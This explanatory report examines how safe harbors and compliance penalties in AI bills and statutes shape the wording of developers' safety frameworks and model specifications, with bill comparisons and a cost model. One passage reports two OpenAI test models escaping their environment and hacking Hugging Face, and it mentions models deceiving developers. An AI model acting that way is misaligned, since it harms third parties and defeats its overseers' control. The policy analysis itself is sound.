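# How compliance-based safe harbors shape the way developers write safety specifications

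## What these safe harbors reward, and what counts as a weak specification

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. In American court opinions the phrase meant a refuge for ships until the 1950s, when, as Davies recounts in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* (2020), it became a metaphor for conduct that carries no bad legal consequences. Some recent bills would protect developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in this way if they publish a safety document of their own and, in some versions, follow it. Such a document is a self-declared specification, in which the developer states what its product does, what risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. A compliance-based safe harbor is one whose condition is publishing or following a safety standard, plan or specification.

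In exchange for legal protection, the developer gives the public a written safety plan. But the developer writes the plan knowing it will rely on it in court, and may word it with that in mind.

### Liability without a safe harbor

A person injured by an AI product can sue the developer for negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes California's standard jury instruction, which defines negligence as the "failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm". The injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and nothing the developer has written settles that question for them. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

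Products liability, which is liability for defects in the thing sold, may also apply. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect means the blueprint itself is unreasonably dangerous, which most courts decide by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. The third kind is a failure to warn of risks that a user would not notice. Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

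The distinction between a product that departs from its design and a design that is itself defective also applies to safe harbors. Some safe harbors depend on conformance, meaning that the developer or product does what the specification says. A court applying such a rule still compares conduct with the specification, but it no longer considers whether the specification was any good unless the statute separately requires it.

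There is a serious case for making that trade. A company that looks for dangers in its product and writes them down also creates evidence for the people who may later sue it. The record can help them prove causation, and it can show that the company knew of the risk, which opens the way to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the worst features of tort law as a way of governing AI, because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks. Protection for publishing could remove some of the penalty for looking. (Ramakrishnan's own remedy is different: regulation in advance, with government or neutral experts checking the developers' work.)

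Even now, companies have some incentive to document their diligence, since they can offer it as proof of care. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the first suits over harm from a chatbot, OpenAI's answer to the complaint cited its testing before release and a safety scorecard it had published. A published safety document can therefore help a defendant even without a safe harbor, but a safe harbor adds certainty about how much it will help.

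### Four legal arrangements

The law can attach quite different consequences to a safety document, and four arrangements need separating.

One is largely unconditional immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Act (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. There are exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law. But a service does not have to write, publish or follow a safety plan to qualify, so it gains nothing under this immunity from how it words one.

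Another type of safe harbor protects developers that publish a required document and keep it current. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a bill known as the RISE Act, takes this approach and does not require developers to follow what they publish.

Some safe harbors protect developers only if they follow their safety document as well as publish it. Under Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, for example, the developer must have published a safety protocol and adhered to it before release.

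Finally, a law can penalize a developer for violating its own safety document. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The section does not protect developers that comply from injury suits.

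Only protection for publishing and protection for following are compliance-based safe harbors. The other two arrangements serve as comparisons. The penalty is especially useful because a developer that can be fined for each broken promise has a reason to promise little, even without a safe harbor. Ordinary liability may have the same effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. Cautious wording in a safety document is therefore weak evidence against safe harbors in particular. To count against them, the evidence has to show that the prospect of protection made the wording more cautious than it would otherwise have been.

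Safe harbors also differ in how much protection they give. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors a full safe harbor from tort claims over users' misuse of a model, but it also sets out weaker forms. One would cover only harms below a set size, such as property damage under $500 million. Another is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would accept, for example, that the firm took reasonable care unless the other side disproved it. Several state cybersecurity laws use an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to raise and prove. In Oklahoma, an organization that holds personal data has been able to use this defense since January 2026 if it used "reasonable safeguards" and gave the required notice of a breach, according to *Reducing Your Exposure*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The legislature wrote that standard,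 so the company can't draft it to its own advantage.

Courts can also shift the boundaries of a safe harbor after the legislature sets them. Davies traces a 1959 exemption that let garment unions apply pressure forbidden to other unions. Congress had defined the exemption precisely, but courts later interpreted it case by case in light of its purpose, and held that it did not excuse a union from its duty to represent its members fairly. A lawyer drafting for an AI safe harbor would have to guess how courts might similarly interpret it.

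### The documents at issue

Three sorts of self-declared specification come up repeatedly in the evidence.

A model specification is a document or set of instructions stating how a developer wants an AI model to behave. The RISE Act's definition includes the hidden instructions a model receives before a user types anything, any "constitution" the developer uses in training, and the developer's guidance to people who rate the model's answers.

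A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, when METR, an AI evaluation organization, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger further safeguards. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. Companies keep revising these policies. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July, and an October 2026 framework from Meta under a new name.

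Medical device makers were describing their own products to a regulator before the AI industry existed. A maker gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a statement of the device's intended use, including which patients it is for. The FDA judges the device against that purpose, so a maker that claims less has less to show. Researchers therefore have a long record of such descriptions to study, although the legal consequences differ from those of an AI safe harbor.

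### One clause in three versions

Suppose that a developer wants to make a commitment about biological weapons. The clauses below are invented. A precise version might read:

> Before every release, we will ask the model the same 200 questions about making biological weapons, with its safeguards off and with every tool customers will have. If specialist graders judge more than 20 answers to be usable help, we will withhold the model until new safeguards bring the number to 5 or fewer on a repeat test. We will publish both scores.

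An outsider who had the scores could prove a breach. If graders marked 31 answers as usable and the company released the model the next day without a repeat test, it broke the clause. People could still argue over specific points, such as whether a small update is a "release". The last sentence of the clause matters as much as the numbers, because without it the outsider would need a court order or a cooperative employee to learn the score. This is an obstacle for actual frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside checks of compliance are still limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist.

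Now a narrow version:

> Before every release of our public chat product, we will ask it the same 200 questions, without tools. The same pass mark and consequence apply.

A breach of this clause is as easy to prove as before, but few things can breach it. The company may sell the same model to businesses through a programming interface, let it search the web and run code, or give its own staff a version with fewer restrictions, and it hasn't promised to test any of these. Excluding tools matters because the highest biological threshold in OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, includes a model that can carry out the full engineering of a biological threat once someone connects it to tools and equipment. If an untested version helps a would-be attacker, the developer has still kept its promise, and might also keep its legal protection under a law that protects developers who follow their own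 specifications. A narrow specification covers few risks, uses or stages of development, so much conduct falls outside it. A legislature can limit the problem with a minimum content rule, a legal requirement about what a self-declared specification must contain.

The vague version is the shortest:

> We will assess risks of biological misuse as appropriate.

Under the invented clause, an outsider with complete access to the company's files could still fail to prove a breach. A developer that ran one informal test can maintain that one was appropriate, and a developer that ran none can maintain, less plausibly, that none was. A specification is vague if its wording does not let an outsider decide whether it was followed. The invented clause resembles real ones. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the twelve frameworks for the research organization SaferAI, report that most of the companies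 hedge even their largest decisions, including halting development, with wording such as "as appropriate".

A vague plan can help or hurt the developer, and the statute's burden of proof decides which effect is stronger. If the injured person has to prove that the developer departed from its plan, vagueness favors the developer. If the developer has to prove that it followed the plan, as with an affirmative defense, vague wording may leave it with nothing definite to show, and a skeptical judge could refuse the protection.

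Most real thresholds fall between the precise version and the vague one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. An outsider can tell which people and which harm each company has in mind, but not what test result would count as significant or meaningful.

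### Wording, motive and safety

Strategic drafting means choosing a specification's wording or scope for its legal effect instead of its effect on safety. A reader cannot determine the reason for that choice from the text alone. The narrow clause above might come from a lawyer who wanted it to exclude business customers, or equally from a safety team that had a reliable test for the chat product but no comparable test for agents.

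The most plausible innocent explanation for a weak specification is that methods for measuring the risks are immature. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes setting and evaluating thresholds for biological risk as challenging. The Forum is an industry body whose members write these frameworks, so it has an interest in the point, but SaferAI's critics largely grant it and accept that discretionary wording may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because it needs flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Narrow scope can have a similar explanation. The AI company Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and self-replication because, it says, studies of them are methodologically immature. This reason is open to doubt, but it concerns evidence rather than liability.

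A precise specification can still provide little safety. If the pass mark in the precise clause were 190 answers instead of 20, an outsider could prove a breach just as easily, but the test would stop almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scoring credits a company for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, largely because Meta's commitments were more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a project that also rates safety practices outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Companies can also break clear promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the technical summary that usually accompanies a release.

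### Four questions for any study

No single kind of study settles whether safe harbors weaken specifications. Four questions help to place each one.

1. Was the legal reward in force? Companies published the early frontier safety frameworks voluntarily, and not in return for immunity. Their vagueness cannot be a response to a safe harbor already in operation, though a company might have drafted with a future one in mind.

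2. Did the text change? A single reading of a document gives its quality on one day. To detect an effect, a researcher needs versions from before and after the reward arrived. California will produce some of this record, though for a penalty and not a reward: the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives large developers 30 days to publish any material modification of a framework, with a justification.

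3. Was there a comparison group? Frameworks also change because the science moves or because one company copies another. Developers outside a law's reach can show what would have happened anyway. SB 53's framework duty, for instance, applies only above a threshold of computing power and $500 million in annual revenue, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Smaller developers make an imperfect comparison, since they differ in more than their legal duties.

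4. Did conduct change? The relevant conduct is the tests a developer runs, the releases it delays and, in the end, the injuries that occur. A company might cut its public promises and go on testing exactly as before, or publish a detailed plan and neglect it. Without independent audits, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that documents little from a careless one that documents a lot.

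## What the statutes and bills ask developers to write

The RISE Act in Congress and SB 3444 in Illinois would give AI developers immunity from certain injury suits in return for safety documents that the developers write themselves. Neither bill has become law. California's SB 53, New York's similarly named RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 instead require the largest developers to write such documents, with fines for violations. Utah protects makers of mental-health chatbots who follow a policy they have filed with the state, while Ohio and Texas give some protection to companies that follow recognized outside standards. California's SB 813 would originally have protected developers whose products a private certifier had approved, but legislators removed that protection before passing the bill.

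The texts differ in who writes the standard, who checks it and what a developer can lose:

| Law or bill | Who writes the standard, and on what | Who checks conformance | Updates | What costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal bill) | Developer: model card, model specification, notes on limitations | Nobody | 30 days after a new version or a newly found material failure | Recklessness or willful misconduct; failure to publish; a late update that causes harm |
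| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | Developer: summaries of tests, thresholds, safeguards, security and monitoring | A court, for conduct before release | No deadline | Intentional or reckless harm; failure to publish; departing from the protocol before release |
| SB 53 (California law) | Developer: its approach to ten listed subjects | Attorney General | Yearly review; 30 days to publish material changes | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
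| SB 315 (Illinois law) | Developer: the same ten subjects, from 2028 | Independent auditor each year, and the Attorney General | As in SB 53 | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| HB 452 (Utah law) | Developer: chatbot's purpose, limits, testing and clinical oversight | A court or agency | Developer must maintain the policy | Departing from the filed policy |
| Data Protection Act (Ohio law) | Standards bodies; the company writes a matching security program | A court | One year to match a revised standard | A program that does not reasonably conform |
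| HB 149 (Texas law) | Standards bodies, for one of several defenses | Attorney General and courts | Latest version counts | Failing to find the violation through testing, feedback or review |
| SB 813 as introduced (California) | Private certifier, under a plan the Attorney General assesses | The certifier | Certifier's plan sets when updates need recertification | Loss of certification; intentional misconduct |
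| SB 813 as signed (California law) | Auditors, under criteria from a state agency | An auditor, if the company hires one | Agency reviews its criteria regularly | Nothing, since audits are optional |

### Immunity for publishing: the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by its proposed start date of December 1, 2025. The bill would give developers immunity for errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or an engineer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model specification and a model card, which describes the product's training, testing and limits, before deployment and keep both current. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

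In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis defends giving developers immunity in exchange for publishing documents about their products. It argues that professionals remain responsible for checking their tools and standing behind their advice, that developers now face legal risk even when trained people use a product responsibly, and that differing state standards discourage investment. A physician could use the published documents to learn what a product can do before relying on it. This reasoning works best for mistakes a competent professional would catch. If no reasonable doctor would have noticed the error, the patient might have nobody to sue, because the doctor was careful and the developer is immune.

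The bill's documents leave unequal room for strategic drafting. Under the U.S. Congress text, the model specification is the set of working instructions itself. A lawyer can't soften these instructions for a judge's benefit without also changing what the model or its trainers receive. (A developer could still move sensitive guidance into training examples, which the definition does not mention.)

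A model card is ordinary prose, so its drafter has more freedom. The bill requires the developer to describe the product "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers", so the minimum depends on what other companies publish and drops if they all shorten their cards. If courts compared each card with the most thorough one in the industry, a single company's improvement would raise the requirement for everyone, but every company would then have a reason to hope that nobody improved. The bill does not define "peers", and an injured client would have to litigate its meaning.

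The documentation for professionals also gives developers a reason to list few appropriate uses and many limitations. The bill grants immunity for errors in professional use generally, not just in the uses the developer calls appropriate, so a developer loses no protection by writing the documentation this way. The list may also help it blame a professional who ignored it. Some of the warnings would be useful, but professionals could miss them if the list is long enough.

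Under the bill, a developer may redact the model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must publish a written justification with each redaction.

The update rule is looser than its 30-day deadline suggests. The 30 days start when the developer deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. A developer that misses the deadline, even by months, loses immunity only if the missed update proximately causes a later harm. Because failure modes trigger the duty only once they are discovered, a developer that does not look for them has fewer updates to make.

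If a published specification forbids a model to estimate drug doses and the model estimates one anyway, ordinary products law might treat that as a departure from the intended design. But the RISE Act does not require conformance to the specification, so the developer would keep its immunity. That immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation survive. A developer that knew its model routinely violated the published instructions would therefore risk liability. One that had never checked would face less risk, unless a court considered the failure to check reckless.

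### Immunity for following: Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill covers only "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through something the model does without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

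Under the size limit, a developer would face ordinary negligence suits after an incident that seriously injured 99 people, but could be immune if the incident seriously injured 100. Dean Ball's private governance proposal includes an option that would instead protect developers only below a set level of harm.

To qualify, the developer must publish a safety and security protocol. The Illinois General Assembly text calls for a "high-level summary" of seven matters, including testing procedures, safeguards, cybersecurity and the thresholds the developer uses to identify critical risk. The developer chooses these thresholds and need only give an "illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take" if a model crosses one.

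That phrase favors weak wording, since it gives drafters little reason to write "will" instead of "may". Two developers could use the same test and pass mark, but one writes that it will withhold any model that fails, and the other that it may withhold the model or add safeguards. Both protocols satisfy the bill. If each developer then releases a model that failed, the first has departed from its protocol and risks its immunity, while the second has followed its protocol and keeps its immunity.

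The bill's adherence condition covers only the period "prior to the release" of the model, yet the developer must also describe how it will monitor for critical harm after release and respond to it. A company could promise round-the-clock monitoring, switch it off a week after launch and still meet the condition, although the bill denies immunity to a developer that causes the harm recklessly. Promises about the period after release would thus commit the developer to little, and a drafter might make many of them.

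A developer could skip publishing and following the protocol if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between its model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. The developer makes that comparison itself, at least until a court reviews it.

The bill also contains several routes to deemed compliance:

- A developer with a substantially similar protocol can agree to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements for general-purpose AI.
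- A developer with such a protocol can instead sign an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for evaluation and lets the government release information about the results.
- A developer can comply with another state's substantially similar framework.

A developer qualifies under the first two routes by making an agreement, and the bill does not separately require the developer to honor it. Under the third, complying with California's SB 53, which offers no immunity, could have given a developer immunity in Illinois. It is also unclear how far deemed compliance extends. The exclusion for intentional and reckless harm is in the same subsection that a developer on the first two routes is "deemed to have complied with", so a defendant could argue that the exclusion no longer applies.

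OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. Its spokesperson argued that the approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, who also teaches law, objected to the exclusion for intentional or reckless harm. Lior said that the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove.

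By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position or, by its own account, clarified it. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer wrote that the company had backed the bill to help harmonize state and national rules and had been silent on the safe harbor. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes the newsletter Transformer, which described this as backtracking. That month legislators passed SB 315, which contains no immunity, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

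The company with the most to gain from SB 3444's immunity disowned it under public criticism. The episode is some evidence of what developers want but little evidence of how they draft, because no developer had to write a protocol under the bill and so there are no documents to compare.

### Fines for breaking one's own framework

The California legislature passed SB 53 because voluntary frameworks had become standard practice but remained uneven. In the act's findings, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature concluded that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. The act, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, incident response and risks from its internal use of models.

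The law lists the subjects a framework must cover at a minimum, but it doesn't set a required level of safety. A developer must include thresholds but can choose where to set them. Because the law penalizes departures from the framework, the developer's description of its safeguards also determines what counts as a violation. At least one developer, Anthropic, has published a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy.

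SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. The act forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the claims were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation with no such exception. A company that sincerely but wrongly believed it had run every promised test could avoid a penalty for saying so but still be penalized for the missing test. This distinction could matter in disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's framework.

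Late amendments, which the California Assembly analyzed, added the exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. An earlier version also required annual third-party audits of compliance from 2030, but the enacted text does not.

California defers to federal standards only on incident reporting. If the state designates a federal rule that is at least as strict, a developer can follow that rule instead, and breaking it then counts as a violation of state law. The developer must still write and follow a framework. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a designated federal standard can replace the entire act to the extent that the developer meets it. But the conditions are harder to satisfy, because the federal standard must also require equivalent independent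 audits.

Both states' acts preserve existing rights and remedies, so a developer that followed its framework perfectly can still be negligent.

These laws also differ from a safe harbor in how much money is at stake. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company required to write a framework. Under SB 3444, departing from a protocol could have exposed a developer to claims for a billion-dollar disaster. The safe harbor would therefore have given developers a much stronger reason to promise less than a fine does.

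SB 315 adds an outside check by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material deviations, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond relying on developers' own documents. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, compared it in the Daily Herald to the safeguards that made cars, electricity and air travel trustworthy.

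An audit of this kind makes false claims of compliance riskier but does much less about weak promises. The act directs the auditor to judge compliance and internal controls, but not whether the thresholds are low enough to catch a dangerous model. Vague promises also give the auditor little to check. Audits could even give developers more reason to write loosely, since deviations from precise commitments are the easiest to find. But an auditor who has to certify something in writing may press the company for terms that can be checked. Illinois will have no evidence either way until the first audits in 2028.

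New York nearly adopted the same rule. Its RAISE Act originally required audits, but legislators removed them after industry opposition, according to the Transformer report. The amended act is another disclosure law and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for these reports.

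Legislatures can also write too narrowly. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked the state to require monitoring of models still in training or evaluation. The proposed duty would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information, which closely matches the July incident.

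Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a framework, follow it and report on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider may rely on the code to show that it meets its legal duties, but adherence is not conclusive evidence. Providers that follow formal European standards, once they exist, will get a stronger benefit, a presumption of conformity. Neither the code nor the standards give a company immunity from injury claims, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have granted immunity to companies that signed the code.

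### Existing rewards for a policy or a recognized standard

Utah's HB 452, passed in 2025, is the closest working example of a safe harbor for a self-written AI policy. A company that supplies a mental-health chatbot has an affirmative defense to certain claims if it wrote a policy, filed it with the state's consumer protection division and was following it at the time of the alleged violation. The policy must explain the chatbot's purposes and limits. It must also describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company tests the product before release and regularly afterwards, and how it responds when a user may be at risk of harm.

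Utah's approach avoids two weaknesses of SB 3444. To use the defense, a company must have been in compliance at the time of the alleged violation, not only before release, and the subjects its procedures must cover are specific to the product. The company still writes the procedures, so it could promise only modest tests. But it has to prove the defense, so vague wording is a risk. This approach suits people who want companies to plan for foreseeable harm without waiting for a regulator to write detailed rules for a new product.

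Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 bases its legal defense on a standard that the company doesn't set. A business that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defense to claims that it lacked reasonable security if its written cybersecurity program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. It can adjust the program to its size and resources, but it can't weaken the framework by rewriting its own document. The legislature presented the defense as an incentive for voluntary improvement, not a minimum standard for all businesses.

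Under Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, a defendant has a defense if it discovers its own violation through feedback or through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. This is nearly the reverse of the RISE Act's update rule, under which discovery creates a duty. The Texas defense applies only to violations of HB 149, which only the Attorney General can enforce, and not to injury suits in general.

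Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, in its original form, offered two legal protections. Developers that met its documentation duties would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care against claims of algorithmic discrimination. A company that found and cured a violation while following a recognized risk framework would have had an affirmative defense. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before those provisions took effect, so there is no record of how developers would have written their documents under the original version.

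### Standards written or checked by outsiders

Having someone else write the standards could address the concern that developers write the ones they will later have to meet. Under Ball's proposal, a government body would authorize private organizations to set standards and certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would receive the safe harbor. Supporters expect specialist bodies to revise standards faster than a legislature can, with the government supervising the certifiers instead of every model.

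SB 813 began as a California version of that idea. The March 2025 version would have had the state Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Certification by one of them would have given a developer an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury presented the bill as a way to reduce regulatory uncertainty and to encourage government and industry to cooperate rather than rely on top-down mandates.

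Legislative staff were much less enthusiastic. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that immunity discourages careful planning and leaves injured people to absorb losses they did not cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify. Certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry, and the Attorney General could have rejected a certifier's plan but not modified it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree on liability law, both opposed the bill.

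The Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation after a model it had certified caused significant harm. But the defense depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury, so the developer could still have raised it against the people whose injuries exposed the bad certification. Such a rule shifts the incentive to draft strategically from the developer to the certifier, whose plan determines what counts as adequate care.

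Legislators rewrote the bill more than once. The California Assembly analyzed an intermediate version that would have had a state commission establish a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". A public body would then have decided what the standards contained. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more modest version on September 9, 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. The law does not require anyone to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

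The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, promoted the framework as a flexible way to act on a recommendation by the governor's expert panel for third-party evaluation. BSA, a software industry group, feared that California would diverge from international standards, but it welcomed the bill's instruction to align with existing ones where practicable.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), replaces the immunity with a rule of evidence. An audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from an AI system. A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the injured person can argue that the standard was too weak or that the auditor missed something.

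## Economic and legal theory of writing one's own standard

A simple calculation shows why a developer might word its promises differently if its immunity depended on keeping them, as it would have under SB 3444. Suppose the developer chooses the specification that minimizes C + pL, where C is the cost of keeping the specification's promises, p is the chance that a court finds a breach and so removes the developer's legal protection, and L is the liability the developer can expect without that protection. Without a safe harbor, the developer already faces all of L, so p is effectively 1.

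### A worked example

A developer might choose between two specifications, with invented costs in millions of dollars. Specification A is short and vague. Its promises cost 5 to keep but prevent few accidents, so expected liability is 60. Specification B is broad and precise. Its promises cost 20 to keep, but the additional testing and safeguards reduce expected liability to 30. Because B makes many definite promises, a court is more likely to find that the developer broke one, with an assumed chance of 15% for B and 2% for A.

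| Legal setting | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | 5 + 60 = 65 | 20 + 30 = 50 | B |
| Safe harbor | 5 + (2% × 60) = 6.2 | 20 + (15% × 30) = 24.5 | A |
| Safe harbor, with ambiguity read against the drafter | 5 + (60% × 60) = 41 | 20 + (15% × 30) = 24.5 | B |

Without a safe harbor, B's promises cost the developer an extra 15 but reduce its liability by 30. With one, the developer expects to pay only 2% of the liability it would otherwise face under A, so it has little to gain from preventing accidents. The accidents still cost just as much. If damages match the harm done, A costs the developer and the injured people 65 in total, compared with 50 for B. The safe harbor shifts 58.8 of A's cost from the developer to the injured people.

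The example combines two decisions, what to do and what to write. A developer determined to carry out all of B's safeguards whatever the law says expects to pay 24.5 if it publishes B. If it does the same work but publishes A, it expects to pay 20.6 (20 plus 2% of 30), so it saves 3.9 by promising less than it does. This doesn't directly make anyone less safe, but outsiders learn less about what the developer does.

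Fining a developer for breaking its own framework creates the same temptation, but a weaker one. If the developer remains fully liable for injuries and also pays a fine for any breach, A becomes cheaper than B only when the fine exceeds about 115, nearly twice the expected liability under A.

If publishing alone earns protection, as in the RISE Act, the developer can publish B, ignore most of it and usually stay protected. It therefore gains little from vague wording and saves money by neglecting the safeguards instead.

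### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

Courts sometimes resolve doubts about a contract's wording against the party that wrote it. The last row of the table shows the case where they do the same with a safety specification, which raises A's chance of breach to 60%. B becomes cheaper than A once that chance passes 32.5%, so occasional rulings of this kind would not change the developer's choice.

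This is an assumption, not a forecast. A specification published under a statute isn't a bargain between two parties. A judge might accept discretionary wording if the legislature had plainly allowed it, as SB 3444 did by requiring developers to state only what they "may" do.

Reading ambiguity against the drafter also doesn't discourage narrow scope. Consider a third specification that is as cheap as A and prevents as few accidents, but consists of two or three exact promises about a single product. It contains no ambiguity, so its chance of breach stays at 2% and it costs 6.2. Without a minimum content rule, a developer facing suspicious judges would do best to make only a few precise promises.

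### What the calculation leaves out

With the safe harbor in place, B costs 18.3 more than A. A developer would still choose B if its other benefits were worth more than that. A hospital might refuse to buy from a company whose safety document was empty, and an insurer might charge less for safeguards it could verify. Employees who joined because of the company's safety promises might leave if it dropped those promises. The people in charge may also want to prevent harm, even harm the company would never have to pay for.

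Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage detail. A detailed specification may attract praise when it is published, but breaking an exact promise brings worse publicity than breaking a vague one. The calculation also assumes that the developer can estimate its chances and cares only about average costs. A company that fears one ruinous judgment would value protection more than the example suggests, and might give up more of the specification to keep it.

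### Care under an uncertain standard

Economists have long studied how much care companies take when they do not know exactly what the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, use the example of a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. Running extra trains or spending less on spark arresters increases the railroad's profit but also the risk of fire. The railroad has to choose before it learns what the court requires.

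This uncertainty has two opposing effects. The railroad may escape liability even if it is careless, which is a reason to be careless. But each additional precaution also makes it likelier that the court will find the railroad within the limit, in which case it pays nothing. To put this formally, let x be the risk the company creates, H(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that a court holds the company liable. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its incentive at the socially best level of risk, x*, depends on the sign of

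[1 − F(x*)] H′(x*) − F′(x*) H(x*)

where the prime marks show how fast a quantity changes as risk increases. The left-hand product is the added harm that the company expects not to pay for. The right-hand product is the cost of making a finding of liability more likely. If the whole expression is positive, the company takes too little care, and if it is negative, the company takes more care than is worthwhile.

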